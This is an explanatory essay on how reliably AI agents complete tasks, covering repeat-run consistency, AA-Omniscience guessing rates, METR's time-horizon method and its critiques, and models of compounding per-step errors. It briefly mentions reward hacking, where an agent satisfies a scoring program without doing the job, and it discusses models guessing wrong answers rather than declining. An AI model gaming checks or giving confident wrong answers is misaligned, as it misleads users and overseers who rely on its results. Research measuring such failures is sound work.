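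Recent leading agents were even more consistent on questions about satellite images. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked each agent 226 questions about changes in land use, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 correctly every time and 20 incorrectly every time, with mixed results on only 13. GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 100, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which is below Opus and Sonnet in Anthropic's range, had mixed results on 83. This is the opposite of Princeton's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, so the relation between size and consistency probably depends on the task.

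Coding results are in between. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested agents on 17 engineering simulation problems, and the best combination of model and scaffold had a pass^3 of 78.8%.

An agent can also be consistently wrong. On one group of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed every task on all three attempts, so its outcome consistency on that group would be 1, the maximum. The owner of such an agent would at least soon learn not to use it for that kind of work.

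### Would high enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

One objection to these measurements is that a sufficiently accurate agent needs no separate reliability test. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. At 99% accuracy, a shop could perhaps live with the remaining mistakes, however unpredictable they were.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for perfect agents, but think 99% accuracy is far too low for unsupervised, high-stakes work. They think reliability would stop mattering only at three to five "nines", meaning 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. An agent handling 100,000 refunds would make 1,000 mistakes at 99% accuracy, 100 at 99.9% and one at 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy.

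Rabanser and colleagues support that doubt by assuming that each tenfold cut in unreliability is as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. If reliability instead kept improving in a straight line, agents would reach 100% within about three years. Their guess is reasonable, since the easiest faults tend to get fixed first, but they offer no data for it. Progress could be much faster if Cotra is right that models lack only one or two abilities.

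The study adds that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so agents will probably stay well short of perfect accuracy for the foreseeable future. This is much less true of jobs than of benchmarks. A shop's refund requests don't get harder when a better model comes out, so an agent could handle 99.9% of them correctly while scoring 60% on the latest benchmark. The objection may therefore hold for one job after another, long before it holds for agents in general.

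Proving that an agent has reached such a figure takes many test runs. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing 99.9% accuracy therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a mistake, and 99.999% takes about 300,000. The 26 clean τ-bench tasks, with five runs each, provide 130 runs, so even a perfect result would only suggest an error rate below about 2%, and only for tasks like those.

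Language models have not reached three nines (99.9%) even on some very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across a family, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

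Much of that fall is arithmetic. A model with a 96.5% chance of answering each of four questions correctly will get all four right about 87% of the time, so the lower figure is not evidence of an additional weakness. Each of the five models solved every family of questions at least once. Their errors were scattered, like the erratic agent's, so a user could not avoid them by ruling out a few families. Across all 18 models, nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

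This is still a poor guide to how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. They also tested models on single prompts, without tools or a scaffold. An agent might do better because it can check its work, or worse because it has to get many such judgements right in one task.

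### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An agent that can tell when it doesn't know something can be trusted with more than its accuracy suggests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this ability with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The rate is 100% for a model that always guesses when it doesn't know and 0% for one that always declines to answer instead.

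Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, even though Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second of all models for factual accuracy. The firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

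Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 59%, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 16. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gives one or two wrong answers and declines to answer about 38. Their accuracy is the same, but a user can rely on nearly all of the second model's answers.

A low rate is not a sign of knowledge. In early September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. That figure can't be compared directly with the later ones, because Artificial Analysis removed, added and revised questions in late October. In the firm's overall index of model intelligence, accuracy on the test now counts twice as much as not guessing, so a developer gains more there by improving a model's accuracy than by reducing its guessing.

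These are questions of factual recall, and a shop's agent can look up an order it doesn't remember. But whenever the records are unclear, it faces the same choice between guessing and admitting that it doesn't know. If it guesses, it will settle the request but sometimes refund the wrong amount. Passing the request to an employee instead reduces wrong refunds but gives up some of the agent's autonomy.

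## Task complexity: length, difficulty and vagueness of the goal

An accuracy figure means little unless you know how hard the tasks were. A shop's agent might settle 99% of ordinary returns correctly and still get most disputes over cancelled bulk orders wrong. People may call a task complex because it has many interdependent steps, takes a skilled person a long time, needs a lot of computation, or has a goal so vague that nobody can easily tell whether the result is right. These features often occur together, but an agent that handles one kind of complexity may fail at another.

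### Four things called complexity

Steps depend on one another when the result of one determines what to do next. An engineer tracing a fault in the shop's payment software can't choose the second test before seeing the result of the first, and an early wrong conclusion can make all the later work useless.

Human time is easier to measure, but a job can take very long without having many dependent steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, gives the example of solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row. METR doesn't consider this a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one problem at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what they have already tried. By the same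 reasoning, an agent that settles 1,000 refunds overnight has done a lot of work but nothing complex. More refunds mean more mistakes for the shop, but they don't make any single refund harder.

Some tasks are short to state and easy to score but need a great deal of computation. A driver with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> different orders, and a 21st delivery multiplies that number by 21. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed route, and a dispatcher could sketch a decent one in ten minutes, but proving that no shorter route exists can be very hard when there are many stops.

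A vague goal makes the result hard to judge, even when the task is short and easy. If the shop's owner asks for a fairer returns policy, a manager could draft one in an hour with no calculation. But two managers might disagree about whether the draft is any good, and no program can mark it. Benchmark designers tend to avoid such tasks because they are expensive to grade, so benchmark scores mostly reflect length and difficulty.

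### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) justifies this on the grounds that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it is predicted to complete at a given success rate, such as 50%.

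METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

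Next, the agent attempts each task six times without human help, within limits on time and the amount of text it produces. A program scores the results. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the job properly, and correct the scores where necessary.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, then

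ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub>(*t*).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each time the task doubles in length, log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) rises by one and the log-odds fall by *β*, which is the slope of the curve. A higher *α* means a more capable agent. At a 50% chance of success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup> minutes. The horizon at any other success rate *q* follows from it:

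*t*<sub>q</sub> = *t*<sub>50%</sub> ÷ 2<sup>ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))/*β*</sup>.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, chosen only for illustration. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3, and halving 16 hours 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours.

| Success rate | Log-odds | Halvings from 16 hours | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
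| 50% | 0 | 0 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.3 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.7 | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7.7 | 4.8 minutes |

An advertisement could truthfully say this agent can do two days' work, although it is dependable only on jobs of a few minutes. The agent works alone throughout the test, so autonomy stays fixed and the curve shows how much complexity a user has to give up for more correctness. The curve is therefore one of the most direct measurements of the trade-off behind the two-of-three claim, at least for software tasks.

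An agent can reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If the runs were independent and the fitted curves correct, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on a task should have come out all successes or all failures, but 83% did. Factors other than length evidently account for much of what makes a task hard for an agent.

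### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

A shop would care much more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one, but METR doesn't report it. Measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people reliably on them. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If a mistake in the scoring program made 2% of the short tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98% and so would have no 99% horizon.

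The choice of slope also matters far more at 99% than at 80%. If the slope in the example were 0.5 or 0.7 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 2.3 or 4.1 hours, respectively. The 99% horizon would be 1.6 or 10 minutes, a sixfold difference.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data gives another reason not to take the 4.8 minutes literally. The formula assumes that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation between length and difficulty from the data, and found that it is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 99% horizon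 in the example falls within the flat stretch, where a small change in the agent's success rate could move it by many minutes.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace. If that is right, higher reliability on tasks of a given length is partly a matter of time. The example agent's 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings behind its 50% horizon, so if horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours about two and a half years after the 50% horizon did. This assumes that the slope stays the same and the growth continues, neither of which is certain.

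### How the older suite ran out of hard tasks

In early 2026, METR released a version of its task suite with 228 tasks, up from 170 in 2025, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that release, which came out before METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026. The last row is a later estimate that Cotra, who had joined METR by then, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

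| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

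The intervals widen towards the bottom because the suite had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Locating the point where an agent fails half the time requires many tasks on both sides of it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

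The horizons also depend on which tasks METR includes. When METR changed its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models were the same. METR attributes most of such changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to new testing software. The estimated time for horizons to double since 2023 also fell, from 165 days with the old suite to 131 days with the new one.

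### METR's November 2026 update

METR extended the suite later that year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

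Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In January, Cotra forecast that models would be able to complete 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, with about a 20% chance that they would manage tasks longer than 40 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so progress has been faster than a well-informed forecaster expected.

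"About a work week" is a rounded figure. Longer tasks should make the estimates more precise, but the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the estimate to more than five times it, so some caution is sensible with this figure too. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours and the slope is again 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours and the 99% horizon about 12 minutes.

It is also unclear how much improvement the new hours represent. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian wrote that it seemed difficult to extend the suite beyond its longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. They added that longer tasks need not keep getting harder for AI at the same rate. If difficulty barely rises over some range of task lengths, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a minor improvement in the model could move its horizon from one week to three, while a major improvement could add little where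 difficulty rises steeply.

Models did worse on the tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The summary in Newsroom America describes the evaluation-design results more favourably, which is hard to reconcile with that verdict. It says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Perhaps METR's staff didn't count a borderline design as useful, or perhaps the two statements refer to different sets of designs. Either way, the models improved within a year, which doesn't suggest a fixed limit. But while a software task has to be one that would take a human a week before the model's performance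 is called impressive, the same model is still only borderline at designing evaluations, where the main difficulty is deciding what is worth measuring.

Training may explain part of the difference. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can tell which attempts succeeded. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, since it may take months to find out whether the direction was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation. The research group found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

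Progress on vague tasks may also remain the hardest to track. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to stay difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Rabanser and Narayanan on Princeton's reliability research, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

### Are the human times right?

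A time horizon can only be as accurate as the human completion times it is based on, and these are fairly rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. For 29% of tasks, it had no valid human measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which made the intervals 14% wider. METR's average leaves out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%. People who give up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so averaging only the successful attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either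 direction. For GPT-6 Astra, that could mean anything from about two days' work to more than two weeks'.

The growth rate changed much less, with the doubling time moving by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that varies with task length would distort the growth rate more. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

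Another problem works in the opposite direction. The people METR times start each task without background, like a new employee or a freelancer on the first day, so METR thinks its times probably overestimate what a professional who knew the project would need. Suppose a freelancer takes eight hours to fix a fault in a shop's payment software, but the engineer who wrote it would take one. An agent that can do the job has an eight-hour horizon by METR's method, but it saves the shop only an hour of the engineer's time.

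These errors would matter most for converting a horizon into wages saved. They matter less for comparing models on the same tasks, because a wrong human completion time for a task affects every model that attempts it.

### Clean tasks and messy work

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and can be scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated expectations and results that no program can score. METR makes this point itself. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

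METR found that horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, although they show similar exponential growth. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, human time may not be a useful measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found only a weak relation between the two, including one on understanding videos and another on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A shop therefore can't assume that an agent with a 40-hour horizon on software will manage a 40-hour stocktaking project.

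AI companies' own data show the same pattern. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap by comparing horizons at an 80% success rate. Forecasters' estimates of METR-style horizons, based on models' general capability scores, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than those estimates between June and October.

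The factor of 33 is uncertain. The longer horizons in this comparison were extrapolated from a different index rather than measured by METR, which may account for some of the gap. The companies also chose their own tasks and their own standard of success. Still, the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the direction agrees with METR's findings on messy tasks. An agent's practical horizon in everyday work is probably much shorter than the one on METR's chart.

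The chart may still be right about software tasks with clear tests. On those tasks, complexity and autonomy have both increased greatly since GPT-4, which managed tasks of about four minutes. The disagreement is about how much paid work is like that.

### Counting steps across real occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. GPT-5 matched a sample of 10,288 of the tasks to the kinds of work and the skills in the database. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

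Benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of American employment. People do 88% of management tasks on a computer, so agents could in principle attempt them, but management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital but makes up only 0.3% of the examples. Wang and colleagues think designers favour fields where they can easily write instructions and verify answers. Most evidence about agents' correctness therefore comes from the fields where such evidence is easiest to obtain.

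The same researchers also measured how success changes with complexity. They measured complexity in steps rather than the time people take, because time depends on a person's ability as well as the task's demands. Software divided records of agents' attempts into a hierarchy of goals and smaller goals, and the smallest goals were counted as steps. Editing the layout of some slides, for example, would have a complexity of two if it involved only adjusting the title fonts and switching the colour theme. When a language model compared pairs of tasks at neighbouring levels, it rated the one with more steps as more complex 82.6% of the time.

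Success rates fell sharply as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering, one of the fields where agents did best. Most tasks outside computing, business and office work had six steps or fewer, so there was little evidence about complex work in other fields. Agents were better at self-contained activities, such as analysing something or producing a document, than at finding information or coordinating with people.

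Some of the decline may come from the method. The small tasks are often parts of the large ones, and a large task usually fails if one of its parts does. The researchers also counted the steps the agent took, so an agent that went wrong and took extra steps could have made a task look more complex than it was. They didn't measure how much the steps depended on one another because they considered this too difficult to estimate from benchmark descriptions. The records come from many agents available by early 2026, so the success rates are weak evidence about the newest models.

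Wang and colleagues then define autonomy as the highest complexity at which an agent's success rate still reaches a chosen threshold. This measures capability rather than autonomy in the sense used here. It also builds a trade-off into the definition, because raising the threshold can never increase the measured autonomy. How much the trade-off matters depends on how steeply success falls as complexity rises. It would barely affect users of an agent that succeeded 99.9% of the time at every level tested.

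They suggest that users look up this curve before giving an agent a job. If the agent's success rate on the whole task is below the user's target of, say, 80%, the user can divide the task into simpler pieces. For example, the agent might write one component of a machine-learning program instead of all of it. Each piece is more likely to be correct, but somebody has to decide where to divide the work and make sure the pieces fit together.

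## Do small errors add up over a long task?

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most long tasks. Suppose a shop's agent moves old order records into a new database in 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time, because 0.99<sup>100</sup> is 0.366. In general, if each step succeeds with probability *p* and any error ruins the task, the agent completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*<sup>n</sup>. The longest task it completes with probability *s* has ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps.

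| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at even odds | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small gain in the reliability of each step can let an agent complete much longer tasks. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a benchmark of short tasks, yet it lets the agent work ten times as long at the same odds of success. So although the top row looks like a reason why agents can't do complex work correctly on their own, the calculation, even at face value, doesn't prove that autonomy, correctness and complexity are incompatible. A buyer can use it to work out how reliable each step has to be for a task of a given length.

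The calculation depends on three assumptions: errors are independent (a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another), the error rate is constant throughout the task, and the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents violate all three to some extent, which sometimes makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts and sometimes easier.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the argument to METR's data on software tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to those data. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed instead that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counting minutes by how long a person would need. Success then declines with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. With a half-life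 of *T*, the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>, and its horizon at a success rate *q* is

*T* × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5).

An agent with a 16-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. The model also implies that an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

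The model fitted the early data reasonably well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, and its difference from the prediction is within the margin of error. But Ord judged the fit by eye and asked for a formal test.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which has a parameter *k* that lets the error rate change during a task. The rate falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a *k* of about 0.37. This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

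Claude Opus 4.6 also fits the half-life model badly. Its 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at only a little over one hour. Some of this gap comes from mistakes on very easy tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers the 50% horizon to 9 hours and raises the 80% horizon to over 2 hours, much closer to the 2.9 hours that the half-life model would then predict. Occasional failures on trivial tasks therefore distort the whole curve, although they have nothing to do with errors adding up over a long task.

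The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. The table compares three agents with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The logistic row uses the earlier example's illustrative slope of 0.6, and the Weibull row uses a *k* of 0.6, which Ord considers typical of AI agents.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 6% |
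| Logistic | 3.2 hours | 4.8 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 20% |

The data don't settle which curve to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, and METR also found that the two fitted about equally well. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A company that needs 99% reliability can't tell from these curves whether to trust the agent for a quarter of an hour or for less than a minute.

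### Does the error rate really fall?

Ord's revised view, that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, may also be wrong. Suppose a shop gives its agent two kinds of job equally often. The agent has a constant 5% chance of failing in each hour of work on one kind, and a constant 50% chance on the other. If the shop pools the results for both kinds, the apparent hourly failure rate falls from about 28% in the first hour to 8% in the fifth, because most of the jobs that survive the early hours are the easy kind.

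Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no logistic or Weibull horizon curve, however precise, can rule out an error rate that rises within every task.

Repeated runs of a task give more information about whether an agent's error rate changes as it works. If the rate within each task is constant, the agent should succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single run of a two-hour task. Succeeding on both short runs more often than on the long one suggests that the rate rises within tasks, and succeeding less often suggests that it falls.

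In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the leading models, requiring two successes typically had the effect of about half a doubling or less. In METR's older set of runs, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, so that a shared technical fault wouldn't make the results look too similar. The newer set is less clear. Three of the five leading models with enough data showed the same pattern, but it disappeared for all ten models when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people on.

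Even the clearer results have another explanation. METR never tests the same task at several lengths, so a two-hour task may be more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. Zhao accepts that METR's data can't distinguish that possibility from errors becoming more frequent during a task.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, which is a more direct problem for the half-life model. At a constant error rate, an agent that solves 90% of 3-minute tasks should solve only 35% of 30-minute ones (0.9<sup>10</sup>). If the two are almost equally hard, its success rate on the longer tasks will be much higher. Human minutes are evidently a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

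### Simple steps, repeated many times

Controlled experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides what a step is. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt supplies both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

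The experiments covered Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% success rate per turn, it would take 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge.

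Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs got longer. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and after many wrong answers, the plausible continuation is another wrong one. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, but they also did worse when it did.

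Self-conditioning matters for agents that could otherwise have recovered, because one mistake makes the next more likely just when the agent needs to notice that something has gone wrong. It doesn't lower the result of the *p*<sup>n</sup> formula, which already counts a run as failed after its first error.

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its history already contains errors. Reasoning removed this effect in the models Sinha and colleagues tested. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate with a history full of wrong answers as with a correct one. Asking a non-reasoning model to check its own answers only partly solved the problem. Most leading agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than the results for non-reasoning models suggest.

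In a separate test, models had to add up as many numbers as possible in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, equally likely at every step and always made the final answer wrong, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 10,000. Each step is very easy, though, and the steps don't depend on one another, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

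*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found that different parts of the same job can have very different error rates. Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, processed 400 records one after another. For each record it had to increase a counter, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never got the counter wrong, and its error rate on the additions stayed around 0.4%. But the chance of a first mistake in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

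Part of the increase came from the design, because only the later records could repeat a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier. The model did not get worse at recognizing codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier. It also began to report new codes as repeats, perhaps because it had so many old ones to confuse them with. The error rate therefore rose because the task became harder. An agent that must remember a growing number of decisions during a long software project could have the same problem even if its performance does not otherwise decline.

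### Older models on chains of tool calls

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula on tasks of 2 to 32 steps, with nine models and 10,664 attempts. In three of the four kinds of task, the model updates account balances, tracks a variable through a series of assignments, or applies a sequence of edits to a short text. In the fourth, the agent must use tools to follow a hidden chain, and can find each link only by inspecting the one before. A simulator checks every result exactly.

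Mittal tested whether success falls geometrically, as in *p*<sup>n</sup>, falls in a straight line, or drops suddenly at a threshold. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But the results on the tool task, shown here for five of the nine models, don't follow the formula closely.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
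| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Under the formula, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. Qwen2.5 72B should therefore have succeeded on about 76% of the 16-step tasks, but it succeeded on only 13%. Every figure in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts per cell, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. A developer who tested this model only on tasks of up to eight steps would have had no warning of the drop.

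Formatting errors may be one cause. In 21% of attempts, the model wrote at least one output that the software could not interpret as an action, and this became more common on longer tasks. A better scaffold might fix some of these failures without changing the model.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third, but this doesn't show that failure accelerates, as Mittal concludes. The agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so later steps inherited earlier errors, and average accuracy would have fallen even if the agents had made new mistakes at a constant rate. Serval's measure is better for testing whether failure accelerates because it counts only the first mistake of each kind.

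The test of context length is more useful. In Mittal's tasks, success fell faster with each doubling of the number of steps when the software trimmed the model's history. But Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history reduced self-conditioning. The two results are compatible if the history contains both old mistakes that mislead the model and earlier work that it still needs.

Mittal's projections for longer tasks are unreliable. They give a 42% chance of success at 8 steps and 24% at 100, supposedly from an average success rate of 61% per step, but 0.61<sup>8</sup> is about 2%.

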